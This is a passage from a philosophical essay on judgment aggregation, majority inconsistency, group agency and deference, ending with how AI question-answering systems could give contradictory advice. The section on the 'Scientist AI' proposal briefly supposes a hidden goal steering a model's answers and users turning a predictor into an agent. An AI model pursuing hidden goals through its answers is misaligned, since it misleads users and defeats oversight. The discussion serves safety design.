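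Majority judgments always pass if the people are consistent and no vote is tied. A set of answers fails only if some rival set never makes more errors than it does. If all of one person's opinions were true, a set would make one error for each question on which it disagrees with that person. On each question, the majority answer disagrees with fewer people than the opposite answer does, so any rival has a larger total of these errors over the whole population. This means that for at least one person, the rival would make more errors than the majority if that person were right about everything, so the majority passes.

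In the farming example, the errors are as follows:

| Answers on p, q and r | Errors if Camp A is right | Errors if Camp B is right | Errors if Camp C is right | Average, weighted by size of camp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, no (majority) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| yes, yes, yes (Camp A) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| yes, no, no (Camp B) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.4 |
| no, yes, no (Camp C) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.4 |

The majority's answers are inconsistent, so at least one must be wrong, but each camp's consistent answers could include two errors. If the size of each camp roughly reflects how likely it is to be right, the majority's answers contain the fewest errors on average.

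This agrees with Briggs and colleagues' conclusion that their standard avoids the ordinary doctrinal paradox. They also prove a new impossibility result, which shows that more complex versions of the paradox can arise even under this weaker standard, for example when the members themselves meet only that standard. Suppose a raffle has four tickets, of which at most two, and possibly none, will win. Each of four people believes that three of the tickets will win and the fourth will lose, and each picks a different ticket as the loser. Each person's beliefs are inconsistent but meet the weaker standard, because someone could be two-thirds confident that each of the three tickets will win. The majority believes that all four tickets will win. This fails the standard because the majority is wrong about at least two tickets in every case, whereas someone who expected all four to lose would be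 wrong about at most two and possibly none.

The weaker standard makes sense for someone who wants to be right as often as possible on separate questions. It can't replace consistency for the canteen buyer, whose answers meet the standard but who would still cancel the contract on Monday and sign it again on Thursday.

### What action needs

The impossibility theorem requires a group's judgments to be complete and consistent. Judgments with both properties are also deductively closed, meaning they include every proposition at issue that follows from the ones accepted. An agent needs some of these properties more than others.

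Completeness is the easiest to do without. The canteen buyer needs no opinion on suppliers it will never use. As Moen explains, a group can even guarantee consistency by giving up completeness, if it sets a high enough threshold for acceptance. For the three farming propositions, that means more than two thirds of the members. The group then accepts p and q, each accepted by 70%, but has no view on r, which 40% accept and 60% reject. List and Pettit dismiss this solution because the group would often fail to form a judgment. That is a serious drawback if the group has to decide about r, since the contract will either continue or end even if the group has no opinion.

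Daoust (2020) distinguishes a duty to be consistent from a duty to avoid being inconsistent, and holds that arguments from accuracy support the second but not necessarily the first. A system with no judgments about farming, for example, avoids inconsistency without holding a consistent view. A model that only reports what share of people hold each opinion would be in the same position.

Deductive closure also matters only in part. No agent could draw every conclusion that follows from its beliefs, and the author in the preface paradox has good reason not to accept the conjunction of all the claims in her book. But an agent sometimes has to draw the conclusion on which its decision depends. A group that accepts p and q but has no view on r could infer r, but it would then condemn factory farming against the wishes of 60% of its members. If it refuses to infer r, it has to explain why it voted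 on p and q at all.

Inconsistency is much worse under closure, where an agent accepts everything that follows from its judgments. In classical logic, every proposition follows from a contradiction, so a buyer that accepted p, q and not-r and drew every conclusion would accept both "sign the contract" and "do not sign it". Inconsistent people can still act, partly because they don't draw every conclusion they could, and partly because many of their conflicting beliefs never bear on the same decision. A buyer could likewise hold contradictory views about the history of farming without ever losing a contract. It needs consistency among the judgments it treats as settled when making decisions, including decisions made on different days if one can undo another. Since it may not know in advance which judgments those will be, it has some reason to remove contradictions before they affect a purchase.

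## Which groups must answer for their combined judgments

The canteen buyer needs consistent judgments because it acts on them. Many bodies that combine people's judgments leave others to act on them, yet we still criticise some of these bodies for contradicting themselves. Nobody blames the public when a poll finds majorities for p, q and not-r, but we would expect a commission of inquiry that published the same three findings to explain the contradiction. Kornhauser and Sager's *The Many as One* (2004) argues that a group's reasons and outcomes need to agree only in some kinds of case. List and Pettit's reply, *On the Many as One* (2005), draws the line differently.

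The debate concerned what the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called integrity, a political virtue. A community has integrity if its decisions fit together as one reasonable person's decisions would. His example of a failure is a compromise law that bans segregation on buses but permits it in restaurants. Each half might win a vote, but it is hard to imagine one person defending both on principle.

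Kornhauser and Sager point out that Dworkin and Pettit seek different kinds of coherence. Dworkin is mainly concerned with whether courts' outcomes fit together over the years. His ideal judge looks for the best principle behind past results, whatever reasons earlier judges gave for them. Pettit is mainly concerned with whether each of a legislature's decisions follows from reasons that the group as a whole accepts. When the majority view on the reasons conflicts with the majority view on the outcome, a group cannot follow both, so anyone who gives priority to one has to explain why.

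### Dinner, the climate and abortion

Suppose three friends are choosing between a bistro and a rib restaurant. Patricia wants the better food and thinks the bistro has it. Lisa also wants the better food but thinks the rib restaurant has it. Jane agrees with Lisa about the food, but she cares more about convenience, and the bistro is around the corner. Two of the three therefore want the bistro. If they voted on their reasons instead, two would agree that quality should decide and two that the rib restaurant has better food, so the group would go there.

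Kornhauser and Sager think it would be bizarre to forbid Jane from basing her vote on convenience. The friends are combining preferences, and a majority vote treats them as equals and roughly maximizes their welfare. Many public decisions are similar, such as which projects to fund and how much to spend on them. If somebody objects to the result, the community can defend majority rule without showing that most people agree on a reason for the result.

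Their next example involves judgments of fact. A community is considering drastic cuts in car emissions, and everyone agrees that the cuts are justified if and only if dangerous warming is coming and no new technology will arrive in time to prevent it. Three expert policymakers must decide. X expects warming and no technology, so X supports the cuts. Y expects both warming and the technology, and Z expects neither, so both oppose the cuts. Majorities therefore expect warming, expect no technology, and oppose the cuts.

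Here it makes sense to ask whether the outcome should follow from the reasons, because the experts can be wrong. But Kornhauser and Sager deny that it always should, since a vote hides how confident people are. These illustrative figures show the problem:

| Expert | Chance of dangerous warming | Chance that no technology arrives in time | Chance that the cuts are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70% | 70% | 49% |
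| Y | 70% | 1% | 0.7% |
| Z | 1% | 70% | 0.7% |

The last column is the product of the other two, which is correct if the two questions are independent. Even X, who would vote yes on both conditions, should think the cuts slightly more likely to be unnecessary than necessary. If the panel voted on the conditions and deduced the conclusion from the results, it would recommend cuts that none of its members had good reason to support.

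Other figures favour the deduction. Suppose X is 95% sure of each condition, Y is 95% sure of warming but puts the chance of no technology at 45%, and Z has Y's figures reversed. Y and Z would still oppose the cuts, but the three experts' average probability that the cuts are needed would be about 59%. Kornhauser and Sager conclude that neither method should be preferred in general. They add that experience may give an expert a better sense of whether the community is heading for disaster than of each step in the argument. That larger question is also factual, and they see no reason why small factual judgments should always take priority over large ones.

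The case for consistency may seem stronger when a group reasons from shared values. On Pettit's view of democracy, a group that imposes something on its members should have committed itself to principles that justify doing so, after giving the members a chance to contest them. Kornhauser and Sager test this on a proposal to ease restrictions on abortion. A third of the group believes that abortion takes the life of a person and would keep the restrictions. Another third would ease them because they violate gender equality, and the remaining third would ease them to protect women's autonomy. Neither of these two groups accepts the other's argument. So two thirds of the whole group want the change, even though two thirds reject each argument for it.

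On their account, the group need not keep the restrictions. People do not always reason from principles to cases, and a woman may be certain that a law is unjust while still looking for the principle that explains why. If both parties are surer that the law is unjust than they are of their arguments, the group agrees on its injustice and can use that as its reason for changing the law. This works as long as the group leaves open what else might make the law unjust. If it also accepts that only a violation of equality or autonomy could do so, its judgments are inconsistent, whether its members start from principles or from cases.

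The paper also questions whether the requirement can be limited to one decision at a time. Suppose a legislature passes three laws. The first makes sense only if A is true and B is false, the second only if both are false, and the third only if both are true. If legislators vote on the reasons each time, they affirm A twice and deny it once. They can hardly tell someone who objects to the second law that the legislature is committed to denying A. The requirement therefore extends to a whole legislative programme, and perhaps to the next legislature's as well. It also becomes unclear whether passing the second law should count as repealing the first.

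Elected bodies also raise the problem of whose judgments must fit together. Suppose that two thirds of the public want to ease abortion restrictions and agree that equality is the reason, but their representatives divide into the three parties described above. If the representatives voted on each argument separately, they would defeat the change even though most of the public wants it and agrees on why. Voters can also be divided in this way when the legislature is not. Kornhauser and Sager think a theory of integrity must specify whether it applies to the legislature, to each representative's constituency or to the country as a whole.

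### What List and Pettit require

List and Pettit reply that the demand for consistency arises whenever it is appropriate to personify a group, which means treating it as one continuing subject that understands its judgments and answers for them. The demand does not depend on whether the group is dealing in preferences, facts or values. Such a subject, they say, understands what its judgments imply, so someone can show it that p and q entail r and expect it to respond. It also speaks with one voice over time, so a view it announced in January is still its view in September unless it has withdrawn it.

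Neither mark depends on what the judgments are about. The friends don't need a consistent view of restaurants to have dinner together, but if they started a restaurant guide and published joint verdicts every month, readers could fairly ask how the verdicts fit together. So a crowd that votes on moral questions may not have to be consistent, even though a panel that judges only factual questions may have to be.

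Pettit (2003) had already drawn a similar contrast in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*. A poll may find that the public wants lower taxes, more spending on defence and more spending on everything else. Since every individual may be consistent, we have no grounds to criticise the public, but we could criticise a political party for announcing the same combination. According to Pettit, this is because nobody can expect the public to police its own opinions. He defines a person as an agent that avows its beliefs, which means acknowledging them as its own and accepting criticism if it fails to live up to them. Parties and companies can do this, so they count as persons, although he concedes that they are "bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic".

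List and Pettit agree that some groups have no need of consistency. Their example is a pool of experts who are right about a conclusion although their majority judgments conflict. The climate question shows how this can happen. Suppose a minister consults 100 experts, and suppose that dangerous warming really is coming but that new technology will arrive in time, so the cuts are unnecessary. Sixty of the experts correctly expect warming. Inventions are harder to predict, and only 40 expect the technology. If their opinions on the two questions are unrelated, they divide like this:

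| | Expect the technology | Expect no technology |
|---|---|---|
| Expect warming | 24 oppose the cuts | 36 support the cuts |
| Expect no warming | 16 oppose the cuts | 24 oppose the cuts |

Majorities of the experts expect warming, expect no technology, and oppose the cuts, so at least one majority must be wrong. The experts who oppose the cuts, by 64 to 36, are right, so a minister who only wanted to know whether to make the cuts has no reason to complain. If an official had made the results consistent by deducing the conclusion from the majority view on each condition, the minister would have received the wrong answer.

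The minister is using the panel as an instrument. We don't expect a thermometer to understand its readings, and we trust it because it has been right before. The minister would need similar evidence about the panel, since nobody can tell in advance that it is right this time. The panel also can't give a good explanation of its answer, because 40 of the 64 experts who oppose the cuts would say, falsely, that no dangerous warming is coming. Only the other 24 are right about both conditions.

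### A poll, an encyclopaedia, a court and a panel

A poll has neither of List and Pettit's marks. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, imagines a television station that asks three viewers whether to show Olympic diving in place of one of two regular programmes. Two want the diving, but two object to dropping the first programme and two object to dropping the second. Townsend denies that anyone is confused, because a different pair of viewers makes up each majority. The answers create a scheduling problem for the station, which would become the viewers' problem if the three of them bought the station.

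Whether an encyclopaedia must answer for its combined judgments depends on how it is edited. Suppose its article on ethics states p, its article on agriculture states q, and its article on food states that factory farming is not wrong. If a different expert has signed each article, readers can attribute the conflict to disagreement among the experts, and each expert answers only for their own article. But if the articles are unsigned and the same editors revise all of them, readers could reasonably write in and expect a correction. The editors can understand the complaint, and the next edition will appear under the same name. Some editors might check dates and figures across all the articles but leave interpretation to the contributors. They would then have to answer for a date that differed between two articles, but not for a conflict between two moral theories.

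Courts seem to be the clearest case for personification, because legal doctrine tells judges which conditions matter and later courts treat the decision as a precedent. Kornhauser and Sager accept that courts could always decide condition by condition, but they would rather let the judges vote in each case on which method to use.

Yet lawyers do not seem to treat even the highest court as entirely a single agent. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* examines how later cases treat decisions in which most justices of the US Supreme Court agreed on the result but not on the reasons. If the Court had a mind of its own, later judges should give its stated reasons the same weight as precedent whether or not a majority of justices had supported them. The study finds no such separation between the Court's attitudes and those of its members, and suggests that people expect less rationality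 from bodies that decide by majority than from individuals. In all the known cases of this kind, lawyers agree about which side won, but legal scholars report that the decisions make confusing precedents. So people accept the verdict as the Court's own but look to the individual justices for the reasons. The confusion still makes these decisions harder for lower courts to apply, which gives those courts some grounds for complaint.

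Whether a scientific advisory panel must answer for its combined judgments depends on what it publishes. If the 100 experts send the minister a table of votes, they serve as an instrument, and the conflict between their majorities is information about them. If the chair writes that "the panel finds" each of the three claims, and answers questions about them year after year, the panel has both of List and Pettit's marks. The minister can then ask how the cuts can be unnecessary if warming is coming and no technology will prevent it. The chair cannot reply that different people hold the different views, because the report attributed all of them to the panel.

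One might object that scientists can write something together without forming a group mind. *A Role for Judgment Aggregation in Coauthoring Scientific Papers* separates what a team believes from what it should write in a joint document. It defends voting on each proposition as a way to decide what to write, and holds that recent objections to such voting apply only to deciding what the team believes. That seems right if readers know that the document records a series of votes. But a paper in which "we find" introduces every claim reads as the view of one author, and if the results of the votes are inconsistent, a reader who believes the whole paper will believe a contradiction.

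### When is it appropriate to personify a group?

List and Pettit's criterion depends heavily on the word "appropriate". It might be appropriate to personify a group because of what it does, what it accepts, or how other people treat it. A government qualifies on all three grounds, so it makes little difference which one counts. The choice matters for a body that advises but never acts, because such a body can qualify on some grounds and not others.

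Pettit argued in 2003 that a group with a purpose cannot advance it by acting on conflicting judgments. His examples of such groups include commissions of inquiry and learned academies, which mainly produce reports and advice. The purpose of an advisory body is presumably to advise well, and the 100 experts advised the minister well about the cuts while contradicting themselves. On Pettit's argument, then, an advisory body needs consistency only to the extent that inconsistency makes its advice worse. We would have to find out whether inconsistent advice does any harm before deciding whether to personify the advisor, and Pettit's criterion would not help us find that out.

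Pettit also says that a group must be able to present itself as promoting its purpose effectively, or outsiders will lose respect for it. This may be a stronger reason for an advisory body to be consistent. But contradictions damage its reputation only if outsiders take its statements to be the view of a single speaker. People don't think less of a polling company when the majority opinions it reports contradict each other.

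*Five elements of group agency* (Pettit, 2023) more clearly emphasizes what a group accepts. On its account, a group agent forms when members go along with a voice that speaks for the group, which may belong to a spokesperson or come from a procedure the members have set up. When this voice announces that the group believes something, the announcement makes it the group's belief rather than reporting an attitude the group already had.

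Someone who says he believes something but fails to act on it can claim that he misread his own mind. A group cannot claim this, because it had no belief to misread until it announced one, though it can still say that it has changed its mind. On this view, a panel that authorises its chair to state its findings must answer for them even if it never acts on them, whereas a panel that only publishes its votes has authorised nobody to speak for it in this way.

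Pettit does not think majority votes on each question can provide a voice of this kind, because they may commit the group to attitudes that no agent could follow. He suggests that members check each vote against earlier ones and reconsider when the votes conflict. If they never resolve the conflict, they fail as a group agent and may have to disband. That may be true of a group that has to act, but an advisory panel could publish contradictory findings for years without being forced to stop, and the people who relied on them would still have a legitimate complaint.

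Acceptance also seems too easy to avoid. A panel could state on the last page of its report that its findings are only a record of votes, while ministers and journalists still quoted them as the panel's view. This is a reason to consider how others treat the group. Townsend argues that members cannot turn themselves into a group agent by their own efforts, because the kind of collective reasoning Pettit has in mind already requires one. He tentatively suggests that a group's status depends partly on recognition from others, just as becoming a good chess player involves recognition from players one respects. If this is right, a panel whose audience treats it as a single authority may have to answer for its findings as a whole, even if its report calls them only a record of votes.

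However, whether a group must answer for its combined judgments can't depend only on how others treat it. Otherwise journalists could make the public answerable for its contradictions by writing often enough that "the country wants" lower taxes and more spending. Townsend's suggestion avoids this because it requires mutual recognition. The group must also seek to be treated as a single subject, and the public has never done so.

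The Supreme Court raises a different problem. Later judges may expect less coherence from the Court when its justices disagree about reasons. If those expectations set the standard, the standard is lower in the cases where the Court's reasons are least coherent. A group could then avoid criticism by contradicting itself so often that people stopped expecting consistency.

The role a group accepts therefore seems the best guide, as long as this includes any role it knowingly lets people assume it has. If a panel sees ministers quoting its findings as one expert's opinion and keeps issuing them in the same form, it has accepted that role despite the disclaimer. It must then be consistent in whatever it presents as its own view, even if its contradictions have never led a minister to a bad decision. The 100 experts could go on opposing the cuts by 64 to 36 and publish the votes on all three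 questions, but their chair could not present the three majority opinions as the panel's findings.

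## What happens to someone who follows inconsistent advice

The majority findings of the 100 climate experts contradicted one another, but the minister relied on only one of them and got good advice about the car emissions cuts. People who rely on several findings at once are more exposed to such contradictions. Pettit (2006) argues in *When to Defer to Majority Testimony — and When Not* that majorities "may make for rotten advisors" for these people.

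Pettit imagines someone who finds that most other people disagree with her. She regards them as no less intelligent, informed and impartial than she is, and everyone reached an answer without deferring to anybody else. She has to decide whether the bare fact that she is outnumbered is a reason to switch sides. (Pettit sets aside the options of suspending judgment or becoming less confident.)

### Three ways to defer

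Someone who follows the advice could change only the disputed belief. Pettit objects that the new belief will not fit her other beliefs. In the farming example, suppose a member of Camp A, who accepts p, q and r, learns that 60% of people reject r. If she gives up only r, she accepts p, q and not-r, which is a contradiction. A member of Camp B who defers on q ends up with the same three beliefs, and so does a member of Camp C who defers on p. Each camp disagrees with the majority on exactly one question, so if everybody deferred in this way, they would all report the same contradictory beliefs in the next survey.

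A more thorough follower would adopt the majority's answer on every question where she disagrees with it, then adjust her remaining beliefs to fit. Suppose Ruth, a newcomer, rejects p, q and r, while the majority accepts p and q but rejects r. If she defers on p and q, she too accepts p, q and not-r. Pettit thinks it would be crazy to defer to the majority in such a case.

Ruth might answer that she will defer until she notices a contradiction and deal with it then. Pettit allows that people can sometimes reasonably live with an inconsistency by keeping it away from their other beliefs, but he thinks it would take a miracle for this to be possible in every case. His argument establishes that the policy is risky, but not how often it would get Ruth into trouble.

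Her last option is to defer on one question and then change her other beliefs only as far as consistency requires. If she starts with p, she accepts p and can keep rejecting q and r, which is Camp B's view. If she starts with q, she ends up with Camp C's view. Both results are consistent, but which one she reaches depends on which disagreement she heard about first, which has nothing to do with farming.

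Philosophers and economists call this path-dependence. List (2002), in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, analyses it for an agent who considers propositions one at a time. The agent follows its initial inclination on each proposition unless its earlier answers already settle the matter, in which case it accepts what they imply. Suppose somebody with no views about farming is inclined to believe whatever the majority believes:

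| Order of questions | First answer | Second answer | Answer that these two force | Resulting view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p, q, r | p | q | r | Camp A's |
| p, r, q | p | not-r | not-q | Camp B's |
| q, r, p | q | not-r | not-p | Camp C's |

Whatever order the questions come in, Ruth's answers are consistent, but she goes against the majority on the last question. An animal charity that could choose the order would therefore leave r until the end, while a farmers' lobby would raise it early. As List points out, whoever sets the order can change the outcome without offering any new information. He proves that different orders can lead to contradictory conclusions exactly when the agent's initial attitudes violate a condition he calls strong consistency. If an advisor's answers met that condition, no one could use the order of the questions to lead Ruth to contradictory conclusions.

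### Why a traffic light is different

Pettit does think deference is sensible on some questions. Suppose you remember a car going through a red light, but most of the other bystanders, who had just as good a view, say the light was green. Condorcet's jury theorem supports deferring to them. If each bystander has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority is more likely to be right than any one of them, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. With eleven bystanders who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 92% of the time.

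The theorem could apply equally well to abortion, another of Pettit's examples, or to factory farming. Pettit thinks the car case is special because so little else depends on it. You can accept that the light was green and give up only the belief that your eyes were working normally. Somebody who changes her mind about factory farming has to reconsider what she thinks about suffering, cheap food or moral principles. Pettit adds that most of us would find it servile to give up a moral conviction merely because we were outnumbered, and he justifies that reaction by this difference in how the beliefs connect to others.

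The exception covers isolated beliefs, and beliefs about what people saw are not always isolated. Most of the bystanders might say that the car had a green light, most that a cyclist crossing its path had one too, and most that the signals were working properly. An accident investigator could safely defer to them on any one of these points, but not on all three, because properly working signals would not have shown green to both the car and the cyclist.

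### How large a majority is safe

Pettit suggests that deferring only to large majorities would be safer. If 70% of people accept p and 70% accept q, at least 40% accept both, so no more than 60% can reject the conjunction "p and q". Someone who defers only to majorities of at least 70% will therefore never have to accept p, accept q and deny that both are true. When he reprinted the article, Pettit added a warning, prompted by the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, that a lower threshold may not work. If 60% accept p, 60% accept q and only 20% accept both, then 80% reject the conjunction, so all three majorities meet a 60% threshold.

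List (2006), in *When to defer to supermajority testimony*, shows that even 70% is too low when more propositions are involved. Suppose four colleagues are planning to open a shop in June:

| | The lease will be ready in time | The permit will be ready in time | The stock will be ready in time | At least one of these will be late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague 1 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Colleague 2 | yes | no | yes | yes |
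| Colleague 3 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Colleague 4 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Share accepting | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Each colleague's views are consistent, but an investor who accepts every opinion held by at least 70% of the colleagues will believe both that all three things will be ready in time and that one of them will be late.

List's general result is the limit mentioned earlier for minimally inconsistent sets. If everyone is consistent, all k members of such a set can each have the support of (k − 1)/k of the people at the same time, but they cannot all have more.

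A population reaches the limit if it splits into k equal groups that each reject a different proposition, as the four colleagues do. Support cannot exceed the limit for all k propositions, because fewer than 1/k of the people would then reject each one. Together, the rejecters would make up less than the whole population, so at least one person would accept the entire inconsistent set.

A follower can therefore guarantee consistency by deferring only to majorities of more than (k − 1)/k, where k is the size of the largest minimally inconsistent set that can be formed from the propositions she asks about and their negations. With the three farming propositions, she needs more than two thirds. As she asks about a growing number of connected propositions, the threshold approaches unanimity, and she will seldom find a majority large enough to defer to.

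Ruth accepts a claim if two thirds of people accept it. Like a group that votes by this rule, she accepts p and q but has no view on r, which they imply. If she then infers r, she accepts a claim that she rejected before consulting anyone and that most people rejected too. List compares this gap between what she accepts and what it implies with the lottery paradox, and notes that only a requirement of unanimity is certain to close it.

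List also defines a weaker goal, since complete consistency may be too much to expect. A set of beliefs is k-consistent if it contains no minimally inconsistent set of k or fewer propositions. Someone who believes a proposition and its negation is not even 2-consistent. If the smallest contradiction in someone's beliefs involves 1,589 propositions, her beliefs are 1,588-consistent, and it would be harsh to call them blatantly inconsistent. Deferring only to majorities of more than (k − 1)/k guarantees k-consistency, even if the people consulted are themselves only k-consistent. This is useful to a follower who rarely combines many answers. If she defers only to majorities above 75%, she can act on any four of those answers together without contradiction.

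The guarantee of consistency disappears if the people surveyed contradict themselves in smaller ways. For example, p and q might together imply r, yet 70% of people accept p, 70% accept q and 80% reject r. All three majorities exceed two thirds, so a cautious follower would adopt all three positions, which contradict each other.

### A foundation that funds both sides

Contradictory beliefs may do Ruth no harm if she never acts on them, but an organisation might act on them. Suppose a charitable foundation has three programme officers, for law, research and rural jobs, who each put one question to a model that always gives the majority answer. The law officer asks about p and gets a yes, so she spends €300,000 campaigning for a ban on any practice that causes great suffering for a small benefit. The research officer asks about q, also gets a yes, and spends €300,000 on a study to persuade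 regulators that factory farming is such a practice. The jobs officer asks about r, gets the answer that factory farming is not wrong, and lends a village cooperative €300,000 to build factory-farm sheds.

Any two of these projects could succeed together. The ban does not threaten the sheds unless regulators think it covers them, and the study cannot lead to the sheds' closure unless there is a ban. If all three succeed, however, the regulators close the sheds and the cooperative cannot repay its loan. The foundation has then spent €900,000 on a result it could have got for €600,000. It loses money whether or not factory farming is wrong, like the fund that bought three tickets on one lawsuit.

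Consistent advice from any of the three camps would have prevented this. Camp A would have backed the ban and the study, Camp B the ban and the sheds, and Camp C the study and the sheds. But if the projects had been unrelated, and each did some good only if the answer behind it was right, the foundation would have done slightly better on average by following the contradictory advice. This is because, as we saw when counting errors, the majority's answers contain fewer on average than any one camp's, if each camp's size reflects its chance of being right. The €300,000 went to waste because the projects interfered with one another.

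The officers could have discovered the problem by reading each other's plans. They would then have known that they had to drop one project, but could not have worked out which one from the model's three answers.

### The same answers as evidence

An animal charity that wants to persuade people that factory farming is wrong could ask the same model the same questions without harm if it treated the answers as reports of public opinion. Most people reject r, so if they are consistent, most must reject p or q. But fewer than half reject p, and fewer than half reject q, so the people who reject r can't all be rejecting the same premise. This contradiction between the majority views is useful to the charity because it shows the need for two campaigns, one for people who accept the principle but think cheap meat is a large benefit, and another for people who accept the facts but doubt the principle.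 The charity would have to ask for the joint distribution to divide its budget between them. Its plans don't conflict, because it never adopted the majority's answers as its own.

It is harder to use people's opinions as evidence of what is true. List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, sets out how a Bayesian would do it in the simplest case, where people vote independently and each is right with the same probability c, whichever answer is true. If h people vote for an answer and k vote against it, the odds that the answer is right become:

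new odds = old odds × (c / (1 − c))^(h − k)

The strength of the evidence depends on the margin in votes, not the percentage. A vote of 507 to 493, with a margin of 14, is therefore stronger evidence than a vote of 12 to 0. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the unanimous vote multiplies the odds by about 130 and the narrow one by about 292. Someone who began by thinking the answer only 1% likely should think it about 57% likely after the unanimous vote, or 75% after the narrow one.

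An answer of "yes", or even "70% of people say yes", gives the client very little of the information needed for this calculation. The client also has to know how many people there were, how reliable they are, and how likely the answer was to begin with. If people are better at recognising one answer than the other, the client needs a different formula, which depends on the total number of voters as well as the margin.

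The client can't simply repeat the calculation for each question either. Suppose 1,000 people answered the farming questions, with margins of 400 votes for p, 400 for q and 200 against r. Even if each person is right only 51% of the time, the formula makes each majority answer practically certain. The three answers cannot all be true, so the client has to consider the votes together and ask what could have produced this pattern.

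One explanation, suggested by List's discussion of supermajorities, is that people who are reliable on simple questions may be unreliable on questions that combine them. Suppose each lawyer on a large panel has a 70% chance of being right about whether there was a contract, and a separate 70% chance of being right about whether the defendant broke it. If both things happened, each lawyer has only a 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% chance of recognising both. So we should expect about 70% to find a contract, 70% to find a breach, and a slim majority to find the defendant not liable. A client who knew how reliable the lawyers were would take these contradictory majorities as strong evidence that the defendant *is* liable, since only about 30% would have found a contract if there had been none.

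The climate experts produced a similar pattern for a different reason. Their majority was right about warming, wrong about technology, and right to oppose the cuts. So a client who sees a majority for each condition and a majority against the conclusion cannot tell what to believe without knowing how reliable people are on each question.

The client must also know how correlated people's errors are. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, criticise the assumption that jurors' votes are independent. Jurors who share the same evidence respond to the facts only through that evidence, so adding more jurors does not help if it is misleading. If most people got their opinion of q from the same two documentaries, the client may learn little more from a thousand votes than from the documentaries.

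Deferring to large majorities is easy by comparison. As List notes, his result requires no assumptions about where people's opinions came from, but it guarantees only consistency. The Bayesian client gets a degree of confidence in each answer, provided she can defend her assumptions. For a moral principle such as p, one of those assumptions is that there is a fact about it that people can get right or wrong.

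### Where advice becomes action

The foundation's model only answered questions, and the officers made the grants. Suppose the foundation replaces the officers with a program that releases the money as soon as the model answers. The model is unchanged and gives the same three answers. But the model and the program together now do what the officers did, so the reasons for requiring an agent to be consistent apply to the combined system. Bringing back one officer to approve the grants would make a difference if she compared the plans and sometimes refused, but not if she always approved.

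The effect of inconsistency also depends on whether the model supplies information or recommendations. An officer who reads "factory farming is not wrong" still has to decide what to do, and may remember that a colleague got a different answer. The recommendation "fund the sheds" already combines judgments about farming, jobs and law, and he may be unable to see that a colleague's recommendation rests on the opposite view. Checking recommendations therefore differs in part from checking beliefs. Recommendations can conflict even if the judgments behind them are consistent, for instance when two good projects need the same plot of land. A single recommendation can also be right although the judgments around it conflict, as with the advice to oppose the emissions cuts. Someone who intends to follow all of an advisor's recommendations mainly needs to be able to carry them out together.

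The hardest case to judge is when many users each ask a single question. A legislator might ask about p and propose the ban, a scientist she has never met might ask about q and publish the study, and a farmer might ask about r and borrow money to build the sheds. The outcome is the same as before, except that the farmer bears the whole loss. None of them received contradictory advice, and none could have noticed a contradiction.

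Arguably, nothing went wrong with the advice. People have no general obligation to agree with one another, and these three might have ended up in the same position by consulting three different experts. Giving everyone Camp A's answers would have spared the farmer his loss, but if Camp B is right about farming, it would have misled people on two questions instead of one. But the farmer took on debt because of an answer from a source whose other answers were helping to make his sheds illegal. Only the company running the model could have known this, which gives it a reason to look for such conflicts that no individual user has. A report of majority opinion would have helped the farmer most. If he had known that 70% of people accept p and 70% accept q, he could have guessed that a ban was possible, whatever he thought about the ethics.

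In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose making AI safer by having it answer questions rather than act. They argue that an AI can be a dangerous agent only if it has intelligence, goals and the ability to affect the world. Their "Scientist AI" is meant to have no goals and to do nothing except give the probability that an answer is true. They acknowledge that its answers would still affect the world through the people who use them. They also warn that a user could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve some goal and having other software carry out the answers.

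*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes training that pushes a system towards a single set of probabilities, partly by removing inconsistencies. The purpose is accuracy and honesty, so the case for coherence holds even though the system is not supposed to be an agent. The system is also meant to treat most of what people write as evidence that somebody made a claim, and to keep that separate from whether the claim is true. This lets it learn from contested moral statements without taking a side, though the paper does not promise that it would arrive at moral truth. If a client asked about p, the system could more reliably say who accepts p than whether p is correct.

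The 2025 design has no memory between questions, so it gives the same answer to a question whatever the user asked before. This rules out the path-dependence that troubled Ruth. But the system cannot detect when an answer conflicts with an earlier one, so any consistency has to come from its training.

A client could reintroduce inconsistency by including earlier answers in a new question. Suppose the foundation asks, "Given p, q and not-r, will the sheds be a success?" These assumptions have a combined probability of zero, so the probability of success given them is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Bengio and colleagues consider this a safety problem because training would no longer favour one answer over another, and a hidden goal could influence the answer. They therefore want to exclude inconsistent assumptions from questions.

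Coherent probabilities do not guarantee coherent action, either. A system that puts p at 70%, q at 70% and r at 40% is coherent, but a payment program that acts on whatever is more likely than not would still fund the ban, the study and the sheds. Bengio and colleagues limit their safety argument to the predictor, excluding agents that others build around it. Their design puts any decisions in separate code that people can inspect, with a check that withholds an output if it seems too likely to cause harm. That check might well approve all three of the foundation's grants if it looked at them one at a time, because each is harmless without the other two.

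## Whether language models reproduce inconsistent majorities

The foundation got contradictory advice because its model always gave the majority's answer. A real language model will contradict itself this way only if majority opinions on connected questions conflict and the model follows the majority on each question separately.

### How often majorities conflict

List (2002), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, calculates how likely a conflict is in the breach-of-contract case. In his model a judge can hold any of four consistent views, every judge has the same chances of holding each one, and the judges make up their minds independently. These are some of his results, rounded:

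| Accept both conditions | Only the contract | Only the breach | Neither | Chance of conflict, 3 judges | 51 judges | 1,001 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 9% | 25% | 25% |
| 26% | 25% | 25% | 24% | 10% | 31% | 54% |
| 49% | 20% | 20% | 11% | 12% | 55% | 74% |
| 51% | 20% | 20% | 9% | 12% | 44% | 26% |
| 33% | 33% | 33% | 1% | 22% | 98% | almost 100% |

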